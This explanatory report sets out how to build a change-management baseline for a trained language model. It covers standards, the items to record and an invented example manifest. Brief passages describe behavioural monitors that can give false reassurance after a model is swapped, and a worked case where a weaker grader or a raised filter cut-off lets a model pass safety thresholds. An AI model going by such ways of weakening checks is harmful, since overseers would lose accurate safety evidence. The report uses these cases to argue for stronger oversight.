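# What to fix in the change-management baseline of a trained AI model

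## What a baseline is and why a trained model needs one

A change-management baseline is the approved, documented state of a system, which the people responsible for it use to judge every later change. The idea comes from configuration management, an engineering discipline that developed around missiles and spacecraft and later spread to software. For a large language model, a program that has learned from a large amount of text how to continue and answer text, the baseline records the model itself and the data, software, settings and safety tests around it. It lets people check whether the model in use today is the one that was tested and approved.

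### Configuration management

Configuration management began with failures that engineers struggled to trace. According to *Engineering and Technology Management Tools and Applications*, staff on the missile programme of the 1950s found that they had prototype units in orbit but poor records of how those units had changed. Johnson writes in *The Secret of Apollo* that early missiles exploded and failed frequently, Congress began to ask questions, and the engineers who investigated responded with change control, documented inspections and configuration management. Many faults occurred where parts built by different teams met. When German and Italian engineers first connected their sections of the Europa rocket, the connecting rings had different diameters. The US Air Force issued a manual on configuration management in 1962, NASA followed with one for Apollo in 1964, and later in the decade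 the Secretary of Defense called for a single system across the armed services.

SAE's *EIA649C Configuration Management Standard* (2019), the current version of a standard first published in 1998, applies well beyond aerospace, covering software as well as "an airplane or a machine screw". NASA's *Configuration Management*, a chapter of the agency's engineering handbook, adopts the EIA-649 principles and names five activities: planning, identifying what to control, managing changes, tracking the current status of everything, and verifying that the product matches its record.

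The unit of control is the configuration item. The *configuration item* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes it as hardware, software or both, "treated as a single entity in the configuration management process". The organisation decides what counts as one item. A rocket builder may control an engine as one item or each valve separately, and the developer of a language model may treat a file of learned numbers or a set of test questions as an item.

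A baseline fixes the state of one or more items. Under NIST's *baseline configuration* entry, people must have formally reviewed and agreed the specifications at a given point in time, and may alter them "only through change control procedures". The approval is the part that tends to drop out. One definition under NIST's *baseline* entry mentions only the hardware, software and documentation of a system at a given moment, which a good backup would satisfy. Another, from the IEEE 828-2012 standard, puts the approval back: a "formally approved version of a configuration item". (IEEE now lists that standard as inactive, though NIST still uses the definition.)

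AI developers can easily settle for the weaker sense, because many tools support it. *Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)* (2026) reviews platforms that version, label and roll back prompts, and concludes that they manage execution but do much less for governance. An auditor can learn from a version history what the prompt was in March, but not necessarily who approved it or on what evidence.

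Change control is the procedure for moving from one approved state to the next. For US federal systems, the procedure comes from NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls. Its current text appears in the *Configuration Management (CM)* page of FedRAMP, the federal programme for authorising cloud services. CM-2 requires an organisation to develop, document and maintain a current baseline, and to review it at a set interval, in circumstances it has named beforehand, and whenever it installs or upgrades a component. CM-3 requires the organisation to decide which types of change to control, approve or reject each proposal, record the decision, implement approved changes and keep the records. CM-4 requires it to analyse the likely impact of a change before making it.

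The catalogue leaves many values for the organisation to fill in, including how often to review the baseline and how many old baselines to keep for rollback, so two organisations can both comply while one is far stricter. The impacts named in CM-3 and CM-4 are security and privacy, so a change that affects neither but makes a model more likely to help with a dangerous request could pass unless the developer adds model behaviour to the analysis.

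NASA distinguishes a functional audit, which checks that the product meets its requirements, from a physical audit, which checks that the delivered product is the one in the documents. A product can pass one audit and fail the other. A difference between the product and its documents is not always a violation, because NASA allows waivers, which are documented agreements that release a project from a requirement. An authorised waiver leaves the baseline unchanged. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Implementing CCM* (2025) likewise has separate controls for setting a change-management baseline, detecting deviations from it, and handling exceptions.

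### Other meanings of "baseline"

Machine-learning researchers use "baseline" in a different sense. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines it as a model used as a reference point for judging how well another model performs. A developer who writes that a new model beats the baseline by four points is using this meaning, which doesn't involve anyone's approval.

Operations staff use a baseline differently, as a record of how a system normally behaves, so that they can notice when its behaviour changes. NIST gives the example of monitoring resources to learn their typical patterns of use. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) applies this idea to language models. An organisation collects many responses under reference conditions, then treats their distribution as the baseline and a material shift from it as a warning.

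This kind of baseline depends on the approved record. *Recursive Governance* (2026) describes a monitor that compares an AI agent's reasoning with a stored pattern of normal reasoning. If the supplier of the underlying model releases a new version, the stored pattern describes a model that is no longer running, and the monitor may raise false alarms or, worse, give false reassurance. The customer's ordinary change control would miss this, because nobody inside the organisation changed anything. *Recursive Governance* proposes a severe remedy, which is to suspend the agent, discard the old pattern, build a new one and reinstate the agent only after it passes validation. In change management, "baseline" means the approved record, and a reference score or a pattern of normal operation is at most one entry in it.

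### How developers make and serve a language model

Developers first collect text from the web, books, code and other sources. They filter it, remove duplicates and decide how much of each kind to use. A tokenizer then cuts the text into tokens, numbered units that are often words or pieces of words. During training, software feeds the model long runs of tokens and repeatedly adjusts its weights, the numbers inside it, so that it predicts the next token a little better. People choose the settings, such as the size of each adjustment, and the software periodically saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions or refuse dangerous requests.

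Post-training shapes that behaviour. Common stages are supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference optimisation on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that score well on some check. The order varies. Among the open models in *Represented but misread* (2026), OLMo 2 7B went through the stages in the order listed above, while Apertus 1.5 8B had reinforcement learning before preference optimisation, then a final alignment stage. The developers of OLMo 3 7B used one base model to make a line of models for explicit reasoning, another for conversation, and a third by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base. The name of a base model is therefore little help in identifying the model a user is talking to.

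To serve the finished model, engineers load its weight files into inference software on a set of chips, often at reduced numerical precision to save memory. A chat template arranges the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt) and the user's messages into one sequence of tokens. Sampling settings control how random the choice of each new token is, and filters may block a request or an answer. Users see all of these parts as one product with one name.

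*Olmo 3* (2025) uses the term "model flow" for every stage, checkpoint, data point and dependency that went into creating a model. A baseline has to cover the model flow and what comes after it, from the serving software to the user's screen.

A hypothetical model has 70 billion parameters (roughly, its weights) and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Post-training produces a 16-bit version, whose weight files total about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. A safety team tests the model, and a separate team runs it for the public.

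### What differs from ordinary software

In most software, the source code largely determines what the program does, so whoever controls the code and the build tools controls most of the behaviour. A language model's training code, however, may contain nothing about medicine or explosives. The model's answers on those subjects depend on the training data and the resulting weights, as well as the prompt and settings.

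NIST (2026) accepts the point in a draft that adapts its security controls to AI. NIST adds machine-learning libraries, data pipelines, model architectures and model configuration files to the CM-2 baseline, and warns under CM-4 that "minor configuration changes could significantly alter model behavior". The draft covers only predictive AI, such as systems that forecast equipment failures or screen job applicants. NIST has planned a volume on generative models, but its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* page, updated in October 2026 when NIST renamed the project, still has only the predictive draft for download. For now, anyone who writes a baseline for a language model has to extend the standard on their own judgement.

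Someone who doubts a compiled program can often compile the source again and compare the results, but a large training run takes too much computation to repeat as a check. *Apertus* (2025) describes a real counterpart to the invented model, an open Swiss model of the same size trained on the same number of tokens. Its main training run took about 6.74 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and some 6 million GPU-hours, excluding failures and downtime. With overheads included, the developers estimate that a repeat would occupy 4,096 GPUs for around 90 days and use 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity. No auditor will repeat such a run to verify a log, so the weights have to be configuration items in their own right, and the records of how they were produced have to be made during the run. Such runs also stop and restart. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) lists one stage of its 70-billion-parameter training, covering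 0.4 trillion tokens, that ran in 21 segments over 158 hours. If someone alters a setting between two segments, a record made that day may be the only evidence of the change.

Nobody can fully determine a model's behaviour from its weights, so testers give it prompts and generalise from the answers. Suppose the invented model gives no harmful answer to 3,000 test prompts. If the true rate of harmful answers on such prompts is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which drops below 5% only once *p* exceeds about 0.001. The result is therefore compatible with nearly one harmful answer in a thousand. On a service with a million similar requests a day, that would be close to a thousand harmful answers daily. This calculation assumes that the test prompts are independent draws from what users ask, and they seldom are. A statement about behaviour in a baseline is therefore a statistical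 estimate that means very little without the conditions under which it was made.

A hosted model can also change while its name stays the same. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), written from the standpoint of companies that build on other companies' models, reports from an exploratory trial that behaviour may drift without any formal change of version. Soto Valero (2026) argues in *Your Model Is a Dependency* that you can pin a model's name but not the computation behind it. That is true for a customer. The provider is better placed because it controls the weights, the software and usually the machines, but only if it has recorded what they should be. Customers often lack records of their own. Soto Valero cites a 2026 benchmark of 26 systemically important banks in which fewer than half had a centralised, tool-based inventory of their AI.

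### As built, as evaluated, as deployed

Because the same weights can be run in many different setups, a baseline has to keep three descriptions of a model separate. The model as built is what training produced, including the weight files, the tokenizer and their lineage. The model as evaluated is what the safety testers ran, which was one checkpoint at a particular precision, with some system prompt and with filters on or off. The model as deployed is what the public uses. Older practice already includes parts of this scheme. NASA sets an as-deployed baseline when it judges a design ready for flight, and under an optional enhancement in the FedRAMP text, organisations list the configurations they assessed and any approved deviations in what they deployed.

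Labels alone will not keep a model's descriptions consistent. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026), a study of the open OLMo 2 models at successive points in training, compared hashes, short fingerprints computed from the files, to identify the published checkpoints. For the 1-billion-parameter model, the files on the repository's main branch did not match the final checkpoint of the training variant that the official description gives as their source. The main version of the 13-billion-parameter base model matched two branches, one labeled as early training and the other as a later stage, which presumably should hold different weights. This was in effect a small physical audit, and it found discrepancies in a project that publishes far more than most. Nobody suggests that they caused any harm.

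In the invented example, the safety team tests a checkpoint on a Monday at 16-bit precision. Post-training continues until Thursday, and the serving team then compresses the final weights to 8 bits and writes a new system prompt. Although every team has done its job, the model that was tested is not the one users will get. The deployed version may be just as safe as the tests suggested, but the tests are no longer direct evidence of that. Someone has to either test the deployed version or give a reason to think that the differences do not matter.

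How well test results carry over to a service depends on how the two setups differ. If the invented model behaved well with the filters off, it is fairly safe to assume it will also behave well in a service that has them on. The reverse inference is much weaker, because good results with the filters on may be due entirely to the filters. Both inferences require an exact record of what the testers ran, which usually can't be reconstructed later from the scores.

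## Choosing what goes into the baseline

A developer who wants a ready-made list of baseline items can start with the AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue of controls in 18 domains from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. In version 1.1, dated June 2026, control CCC-06, "Change Management Baseline", requires an organisation to establish, document and implement baselines for authorised changes to its assets, and to review and update them at least once a year or when something significant changes. Models, datasets and prompts are mentioned only in the accompanying guidance, which comes in two sets that are not fully consistent.

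### What CCC-06 covers

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) tell auditors to check that a developer has defined what is "in baseline" for six groups of things:

- model architecture and code
- the composition of the training data, and the pipelines that preprocess it
- training configurations and hyperparameters (settings that people choose, such as the learning rate)
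- model artifacts, meaning weights and checkpoints, tokenizers and vocabularies, and any quantised (lower-precision) or distilled (smaller, imitating) variants
- evaluation benchmarks and metrics with their acceptance thresholds, including those for safety, alignment and robustness
- distribution and runtime configurations, such as API parameters, constraints and versioning

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), written for the people who build the baseline, gives a different list. It includes model files with their versions, training datasets, and hyperparameters. It also includes the configuration of the system and its orchestration software, the underlying infrastructure, and access rules. It omits tokenizers and acceptance thresholds, although a separate point calls for developers to validate behaviour against predefined criteria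 such as fairness and robustness. A team could cover every item on this list and still fail an audit, so it makes sense to combine the two lists.

The implementation guidelines also call for "functional baselines", which are sets of representative prompts and expected outputs that developers use to test each updated model. A language model that samples its words rarely gives the same answer twice, so the expected output usually has to be a criterion, such as "refuses and gives no quantities", rather than an exact text. In this report's terms, a functional baseline is a regression test and is one configuration item in the approved baseline.

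The auditing guidelines give five examples of a significant change that calls for a review outside the yearly cycle: a major change of architecture, a material shift in training data, a new training framework or environment, a critical vulnerability, and a major change to distribution or runtime. They don't quantify "major" or "material", and the implementation guidelines leave each organisation to set its own criteria for a material deviation. Those criteria matter more than the yearly deadline, because a service that changes every week will go through about fifty updates between annual reviews. A new system prompt, for example, triggers an early review only if somebody decides that it is a major runtime change.

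Auditors also have to sample recent or risky changes, such as a tokenizer update or a new safety filter, and trace each one from end to end. They look for the approved change record, the linked versions of code, data and artifacts, evidence that the training run is reproducible or traceable, test results compared with the previous version, and a release that matches the approval. Developers can run the same trace before an audit. If they cannot trace a recent filter change this way, the baseline is incomplete, even if its documentation appears complete.

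### How other frameworks compare

The *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* from OWASP, a non-profit known for its web-security standards, is a stricter and more technical counterpart. It has 12 chapters containing 191 requirements, each at one of three levels. Level 1 is for every AI system, level 2 for most production systems, and level 3 for critical or high-value ones. The chapter on change control is *C3 Model Lifecycle Management & Change Control*. In an April 2026 text of that chapter, whose details may differ from the stable release, even level 1 requires safety evaluations with pass/fail thresholds, and signatures on weights, tokenizers, adapters and the models that act as safety filters. Only level 3 requires that a model that fails be blocked automatically, so a production system at level 2 needs a threshold but no mechanism to stop a release that falls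 below it.

US government guidance covers both thresholds and serving in less detail. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024), published by NIST as SP 800-218A, recommends protecting weights, training data, pipelines and reward models (models that score answers during training). It also recommends hashes or signatures for released components, a record of where data came from, and new tests whenever developers retrain a model or add a data source. But it covers only cybersecurity risk and excludes the deployment and operation of AI systems. It sets criteria for security checks but none for harmful answers. It also gives low priority to archiving each release with its supporting files. That may be reasonable if the main concern is intruders, but a change-control team can't roll back without the archive.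 NIST is revising the parent framework and released a draft of version 1.2 for comment in December 2025, according to its *Secure Software Development Framework* page.

NIST's other project, the set of AI overlays for its SP 800-53 controls, has been renamed. An executive order of September 29, 2026 required federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", so the Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems, or COSAiS, became COSIS, according to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* page. The new name could mislead, but the scope is unchanged. NIST plans overlays for five uses and hopes to finish them in 2027. The one for developers would map SP 800-53 controls to the artifacts in SP 800-218A, and NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* lists it as "resources pending". In the draft for predictive AI, NIST applies its advice on baseline configuration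 to model training and maintenance but not to deployment, although it applies impact analysis continuously. NIST also expects organisations not to deploy models that miss their own quality metrics.

In the European Union, developers of general-purpose models can use the *Model Documentation Form*, a template that accompanies an EU code of practice. The copy from Dastra, a compliance vendor, starts with the provider's legal name, the model's name and public versions, and evidence of its authenticity. The form describes a model to regulators and to companies that build on it. It has no field for a test result that would block a release, or for the system prompt currently in use.

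SPDX and CycloneDX are file formats for bills of materials, which are machine-readable lists of the components in a piece of software. The OWASP chapter requires a bill of materials for deployed models at level 1 and gives these two formats as examples. The formats specify where to record a file's hash, but the developer chooses which files to include. The AI profile in SPDX 3.0 has a field called "metricDecisionThreshold", which holds the cut-off used to compute a metric, such as the probability above which a classifier's output counts as a yes. The field's name could be mistaken for a release criterion.

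| Source | Force | Main components | Release thresholds | Serving settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance, CCC-06 | Voluntary | Code, data, training settings, weights, tokenizers, compressed variants, tests | Yes, including safety | In general terms; system prompts not named |
| *C3 Model Lifecycle Management & Change Control* | Voluntary | Weights, tokenizers, adapters, filter models, reward models | Yes, from level 1 | Prompt templates, agent policies, tool definitions; no sampling settings |
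| Booth and colleagues, SP 800-218A | Voluntary outside the US government | Weights, data, reward models, pipelines, provenance | Security checks only | Out of scope |
| NIST, predictive overlay | Draft | Infrastructure, software stack, data pipelines, model configuration | The organisation's own quality metrics | Baseline advice not assigned to deployment |
| *Model Documentation Form* | Voluntary route to a legal duty | Identity, architecture, training process, data, computing power | None | Hardware and software needs; no live settings |
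| SPDX 3.0 | File format | Files, hashes, hyperparameters, datasets, metrics | No dedicated field | Software packages; the rest needs extensions |
| CycloneDX (from 1.5) | File format | Files, hashes, datasets, a model card with metrics | No dedicated field | Software and services; the rest needs extensions |

### Law and voluntary guidance

Of the sources in the table, only the Form is based on a law that binds private developers. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) ties it to Article 53(1)(a) and (b) of the EU's AI Act, which require providers to keep technical documentation and to inform companies that build on their models. Those duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but signing the Code is voluntary, according to Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* (2025). A provider can legally skip the Form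 if it documents the required information another way. The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for new models in August 2026 and gains it for older models in August 2027, according to Hill (2025), in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Code exempts qualifying open-source models unless they pose systemic risk, as Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published final version of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* notes.

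Companies that build on the model are supposed to receive their part of the Form without asking, while the AI Office and national authorities get theirs only on request. In practice, the Form is an extract from the baseline for outsiders, so a developer with a good baseline should be able to fill it in within days.

The legal duty can also cover less than a baseline needs. Under the text of the Code at artificialintelligenceact.eu, a company that fine-tunes someone else's model, and so becomes the provider of the modified one, has to document only its modification. For change control, the company also needs at least the original model's exact version and hash, because the fine-tuned model inherits most of its behaviour from the original.

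The remaining guidance is binding only if someone requires it, for example a customer who writes it into a contract. OWASP suggests citing individual requirements when assessing vendors.

### Three tests for including an item

None of these lists can cover every component of a real service. For an unlisted component, a team can ask whether it affects behaviour, whether it could be recovered from the other items alone, and whether it affects the safety evidence.

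An item belongs in the baseline if it passes either the behaviour test or the evidence test. It passes the behaviour test if changing it alone could alter what users receive, either now or after somebody rebuilds the model from the record. It passes the evidence test if changing it would make the existing safety results a worse guide to the service. A third test, the recovery test, is whether the team could rebuild the item exactly from other items, and it mostly determines how to store the item. If nobody could rebuild it, the team needs a copy.

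| Item | Changes behaviour? | Recoverable from other items? | Weakens the evidence? | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final weights | Yes | No, in practice | Yes | Copy |
| 8-bit version of the weights | Yes | Often, with the same tool and settings | Yes | Hash at least; a copy is safer |
| System prompt | Yes | No | Yes | Copy of the template |
| Safety filter | Yes | No | Yes, for claims about the service | Copy, including its cut-off |
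| Training seed | Only on a rebuild | No | Slightly | Copy |
| Evaluation seed | No | No | Yes | Copy |
| Grader | No, unless used in training | Rarely | Yes | Copy, or description if hosted |
| Retrieval index | Yes | Often, from stored documents | Yes | Rules, plus the tested snapshot |
| Colours of the chat window | No | No | No | Leave out |

Deciding what to record is harder for system prompts than for weights or window colours. Prompts belong in the baseline because a one-line instruction can change how a model handles a whole subject, but software often assembles the prompt for each request, adding the date, the user's name or a list of tools. The baseline should hold the template and the rules for filling it, because storing every finished prompt would turn it into a log of requests. The developer also cannot approve every prompt that business customers write, but it can include in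 the baseline the default prompt, the limits on what customers may change, and a sample of customer prompts for the safety tests. The OWASP chapter requires version control and an approved review before deployment for prompt templates, even at level 1. CCC-06 would cover them only under a generous reading of "runtime configurations".

The baseline should include the grader, which is the program, model or person that decides whether a test answer was harmful. Graders are easy to overlook because users never see them. Suppose a grader flags 30 of the invented model's 3,000 test answers, or 1%, and the model fails because the release threshold is 0.8%. The team then adopts a faster grader that misses a third of those answers and flags only 20, or about 0.67%, so the model passes with the same weights. If the baseline left out the grader, the team would record this as an improvement in safety.

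If the grader is another company's hosted model, the team has no file to copy or hash. It can instead follow the OWASP chapter's rules for hosted models, which at level 2 require logs of the exact model identifier the provider returned, or an explicit note that it returned none. The team should also keep the graded answers, so that a different grader can score them later if the hosted one changes or disappears.

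For a safety filter, the baseline must include the cut-off, any word lists and the order in which filters run, as well as the model file. Many filters give each message a score and block it if the score is above a cut-off. Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.9 lets much more through without changing any weights, so a hash of the filter's weights would still match. After such a change, results from tests run with the filters off still apply to the bare model, but earlier tests no longer support claims about the filtered service.

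"Random seed" covers several things. A training seed fixes choices such as the starting weights and the order of the data. It has no effect on a finished model, and on large clusters it seldom reproduces a run exactly, because parallel hardware may add numbers in a different order. Recording it still takes only a few bytes, and the Cloud Security Alliance includes seeds among the things auditors should check for reproducibility, under the separate control CCC-02. An evaluation seed affects which answers the testers saw, so anyone who wants to repeat a surprising result will need it. If a public service draws a new seed for each request, as is normal, the baseline should record that rule instead of a seed value.

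Retrieval indexes, the searchable stores of documents from which a service fetches passages to put before the model, are the hardest of these cases. If the invented service searches a help library that updates every hour, and each update counts as a new baseline, the team would have to approve 8,760 baselines a year. But leaving the index out is also risky, because one bad document can put dangerous or false instructions into an answer. A workable compromise is to put the rules for the index in the baseline: which sources may enter it, how the software divides documents into passages, which model it uses to match passages to questions, and how many passages it returns. Documents can then change within those rules, while a new source counts as a change to the baseline. The team should separately keep the snapshot of the index that it used in the safety tests. An approved source can still publish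 something harmful an hour after the tests, and only monitoring will catch that.

### Copies, hashes and descriptions

The team can restore an item from a copy, but a hash only lets them check whether a candidate matches the original. If someone deletes a prompt and the manifest contains only its hash, the team can rule out wrong versions but cannot recover the right one. A description, such as "human experts tried for two days to obtain weapon instructions", does not let the team do either. It is the weakest kind of entry, but some items can only be recorded this way.

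Copying often costs less than people expect. The invented model's weights take up 140 gigabytes, and its 15 trillion training tokens, at four bytes each, take up about 60 terabytes. Storing the tokens costs around $1,200 a month, or $14,400 a year, at an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte per month. By comparison, the real Apertus model of the same size took 6 million GPU-hours to train, which would cost $12 million at an assumed $2 an hour. The raw web pages from before filtering may be many times larger than the training tokens, and the developer may have to delete some of them for legal reasons. It could keep hashes of the deleted pages, along with the filtering code and a description of the sources.

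Hashes take even fewer resources. A machine that reads one gigabyte a second needs a little over two minutes to hash the weights and about 17 hours to hash the tokenised corpus, or ten minutes for the corpus if a hundred machines share the work. The team can therefore hash nearly every file, including those it also copies. A hash shows that a file has not changed since somebody recorded the hash. Signatures are needed to establish who recorded it and whether they had the authority to, and they are especially important for weight files.

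Descriptions deserve more care because no machine can check them. Each should have a date and a named owner. Each should also list known gaps. Booth and colleagues recommend that developers document which data have no known origin and which parts of a model their secure practices do not cover. An auditor can follow up on "origin unknown for 2% of documents", but a blank field could mean either that there are no gaps or that nobody looked.

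### A skeleton manifest

The manifest below is for the invented 70-billion-parameter model, and every name, date and number in it is made up. It records the model separately as built, as evaluated and as deployed. "Copy" means the team stores the file as well as its hash.

```yaml
# INVENTED EXAMPLE. Hashes shortened.
baseline: EX70B-7
replaces: EX70B-6              # stored whole, for rollback
approved_by: [model owner, safety lead]
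approved_on: 2026-11-20
change_record: CR-412
review_due: 2027-11-20

as_built:
  raw_sources:       {version: 4,  held: hash, sha256: 5be1...}
  tokenised_corpus:  {version: 4,  held: copy, sha256: 90fa...}
  data_pipeline:     {version: 28, held: copy, sha256: 07ac...}
  training_code:     {version: 31, held: copy, sha256: c94d...}
  training_settings: {version: 12, held: copy, sha256: 1f60...}  # with seeds
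  reward_model:      {version: 5,  held: copy, sha256: a2e8...}
  weights_16bit:     {version: 7,  held: copy, sha256: 88d3...}
  weights_8bit:      {version: 7,  held: copy, sha256: e417...,
                      made_from: weights_16bit}
  tokenizer:         {version: 2,  held: copy, sha256: 3bb9...}
  chat_template:     {version: 6,  held: copy, sha256: d05f...}

as_evaluated:
  model: [weights_8bit, tokenizer, chat_template]
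  settings_from: as_deployed   # same prompt, sampling and software
  safety_filter: off
  retrieval_snapshot: {version: 2026-11-09, held: copy, sha256: 61c7...}
  test_set:    {version: 9,  held: copy, sha256: b38e...}
  harness:     {version: 17, held: copy, sha256: 4da2...}
  grader:      {held: description, provider: ExampleCo,
                model_id: judge-3, used: 2026-11-10 to 2026-11-14}
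  thresholds:  {version: 3,  held: copy, sha256: fe09...}
  results:     {version: 1,  held: copy, sha256: 7c55...}

as_deployed:
  model: [weights_8bit, tokenizer, chat_template]
  system_prompt:    {version: 22, held: copy, sha256: 2a9b...}
  safety_filter:    {version: 14, held: copy, sha256: c1d6..., cutoff: 0.5}
  sampling:         {temperature: 0.7, top_p: 0.95, seed: new per request}
  serving_software: {version: 40, held: copy, sha256: 95e3...}
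  hardware:         {held: description, type: ExampleChip-4, chips: 8}
  retrieval_rules:  {version: 8,  held: copy, sha256: 0b7f...}

differences:
  - Filter off in tests, on in service. Accepted by safety lead.
  - Live index newer than tested snapshot. Accepted within retrieval_rules.
not_covered:
  - Origin unknown for 2% of training documents.
  - Grader is a hosted model; provider may change it.
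```

The evaluated and deployed models use the same 8-bit weights, which prevents the mix-up in the earlier example. Someone has to name every remaining mismatch in the "differences" list. A real manifest would be longer. The single line for training settings might stand for several hundred values across a dozen stages, and the line for the corpus would point to a separate list of file hashes.

A developer can export most of the "as built" part to SPDX or CycloneDX so customers' tools can read it. Approvals, thresholds and accepted differences fit these formats less well and will probably need custom fields or a linked document.

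### Cost, staleness and risk

The objection that a complete record takes too much work and soon goes out of date has some merit. The Alliance's audit guidance for just one neighbouring control, on unauthorised changes, calls for separate access rules for architecture code, training data, hyperparameters, weights, safety mechanisms and benchmarks. Suppose the invented service makes 20 changes a week, about 1,000 a year, and each takes one person-day to document and review. The work would keep four to five people busy full-time. Engineers under pressure would bundle changes together or skip the procedure. A neglected record can also do more harm than no record, because people keep trusting it.

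The usual reply is that the level of detail can depend on the risk. Booth and colleagues say that their publication "is not a checklist", and tell organisations to weigh risk, cost and feasibility when deciding how much effort to put into each practice. OWASP's three levels reflect the same idea. If 50 of the 1,000 changes get a full day of review and the other 950 get ten minutes each, the total falls from 1,000 person-days to about 70.

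That saving depends on picking the right 50. The behaviour and evidence tests rank changes better than size does, because they are based on what an item can affect rather than how much of it somebody edited. NIST's warning about minor configuration changes applies here too, since a one-word edit to a system prompt can matter more than a thousand new lines in a billing module.

Risk is also a poor guide to what a team can leave unrecorded. The OWASP chapter lists checksums of training data only at level 3, together with a map of which services use which model. A team can draw up the map later, but once somebody has altered or deleted the data, nobody can compute its original hash. A model's risk rating can also rise after training, for example when testers find that it is better at attacking computer systems than its developers expected. By then the easiest time to make the record has passed.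 So it seems wiser to record broadly from the start, at least with hashes, and to save effort by reviewing some changes less deeply.

Having the training and deployment software write the manifest as it runs prevents much of the staleness, because the file entries update automatically. The software must not approve its own entries, though, or the manifest would only record whatever happened to be running. It also cannot check whether the description of a hosted grader is still true, or whether last year's reason for a threshold still holds. Those entries need an owner and an expiry date, and a yearly check is probably too infrequent for a service that changes every week.

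## Training data, code and training settings

The invented manifest gives the corpus, the data pipeline, the training code and the training settings one line each. Those lines cover most of the work that went into the model, and nobody can reconstruct much of it once the files are gone and the engineers have moved on. Years later, people may need the record to find out whether a suspect document was in the corpus, which model wrote a batch of training examples, or what an engineer changed when a run went wrong. The Cloud Security Alliance's implementation guidelines call for audit evidence with "traceability between model versions, training data, and deployed systems".

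*Olmo 3* has one of the fullest public records of this kind, because Ai2, the institute that made the model, released the data, code, intermediate checkpoints and training logs. Ai2 published new training software in October 2026, but announced no successor to the model from August to November.

### From source to training file

The web portion of the Olmo data began as 104 dumps from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and the developers then discarded most of it. The right-hand column below suggests what a baseline needs at each step for someone else to reproduce the same files.

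| Step | Documents left | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Text extraction | 252.6 billion | Names and dates of the dumps; extractor version |
| Rule-based filters | 38.8 billion | Blocklists, length limits, language classifier |
| Removing exact copies | 12.8 billion | Hash method |
| Removing near copies | 9.8 billion | Similarity settings, shards, which copy survives |
| Removing repeated passages | 9.7 billion | Minimum length, shards |
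| Selecting the training mix | 3.15 billion | Topic weights, quality scores, repeat counts |

Some of these technical settings affect the content of the training data. To find near copies, the developers split the corpus into 32 shards, searched within each one, and kept the most recently crawled document from each group. With a different number of shards, a somewhat different set of pages would probably have been kept. Keeping the latest copy also means that a recently vandalised page can replace a clean older version.

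Many filters are themselves models. The Olmo quality filter was trained to recognize good text using examples that the developers chose, and two of Google's Gemma 3 models flagged PDF documents that exposed personal information. Each such filter needs its own entry, with a hash of its weights and a copy of any prompt. Tool versions matter too, since the developers extracted text from PDFs with versions 0.1.49 to 0.1.53 of one program, and a record of the program's name alone would not show which version produced which text.

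Every source needs its own snapshot date. In Olmo's training data, for example, the encyclopedia text ends in March 2023, the scientific papers with original formatting in April 2023, and the web pages in December 2024. The record should also include a copy of each licence from the day of collection, since publishers change their terms. For machine-written text, the licence may depend on the model that wrote it. The Olmo developers liked a dataset called SwallowMath, but it carried extra restrictions because Meta's Llama models had generated it, so they used the same prompt with Qwen3 to generate their own version.

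A list of sources doesn't specify mixture proportions, but they are easy to omit because the list seems to cover them. The Olmo pool contained 137 billion tokens of code and the training mix contained 409 billion, so training used the average piece of code about three times. It used the average mathematical web page about four and a half times, and only about a third of the web documents were included. A developer could reverse these emphases without changing the published list of sources.

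A baseline should hold the final proportions of the training data mixture, with a short note on where they came from, because nobody could work them out from the data alone. The Olmo developers trained many tiny models of 30 million parameters, each on a different mixture, and scored them on a set of test tasks. They then fitted a formula to predict which mixture would score best, subject to a limit on repetition. For web text, they did this on an older public corpus because their own was not ready, and assumed that the result would carry over.

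This method lets test questions influence the training data even when none of them appears in it. The record should separate the tests that guided decisions about the data from held-out tests, which developers don't use for those decisions. The Olmo developers held back four benchmarks until release. Storing hashes and copies of both groups of tests also makes it possible to search the corpus later for leaked questions.

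The last step is tokenising the documents, shuffling them and packing them into sequences of fixed length. The order of these operations matters. The software used in *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) shuffled documents before packing them, so a new random seed created new sequences as well as a new order. A seed therefore describes the training order only together with the exact packing code. Even the publicly downloadable Olmo mixes are reconstructions of what the training runs sampled. They may well be accurate, but having the data loader log each sequence as it serves it is safer. At 8,192 tokens per sequence, the invented model's 15 trillion tokens make about 1.8 billion sequences, and a log with eight bytes for each would take up about 15 gigabytes.

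### Why a description is weaker than a snapshot

The EU's *Model Documentation Form* recommends about 300 words on how the provider cleaned and processed its data, 200 on the data's scope and main characteristics, and 400 on the training process. The AI Office receives the size of the dataset to two significant figures. The form mentions a secure hash only as evidence that the model is authentic. This is a reasonable amount of detail for a regulator who wants to know what kind of model it is. But a reported size of 1.5 × 10¹³ tokens fits any corpus between 14.5 and 15.5 trillion tokens, and attackers may need far fewer tokens than that one-trillion range.

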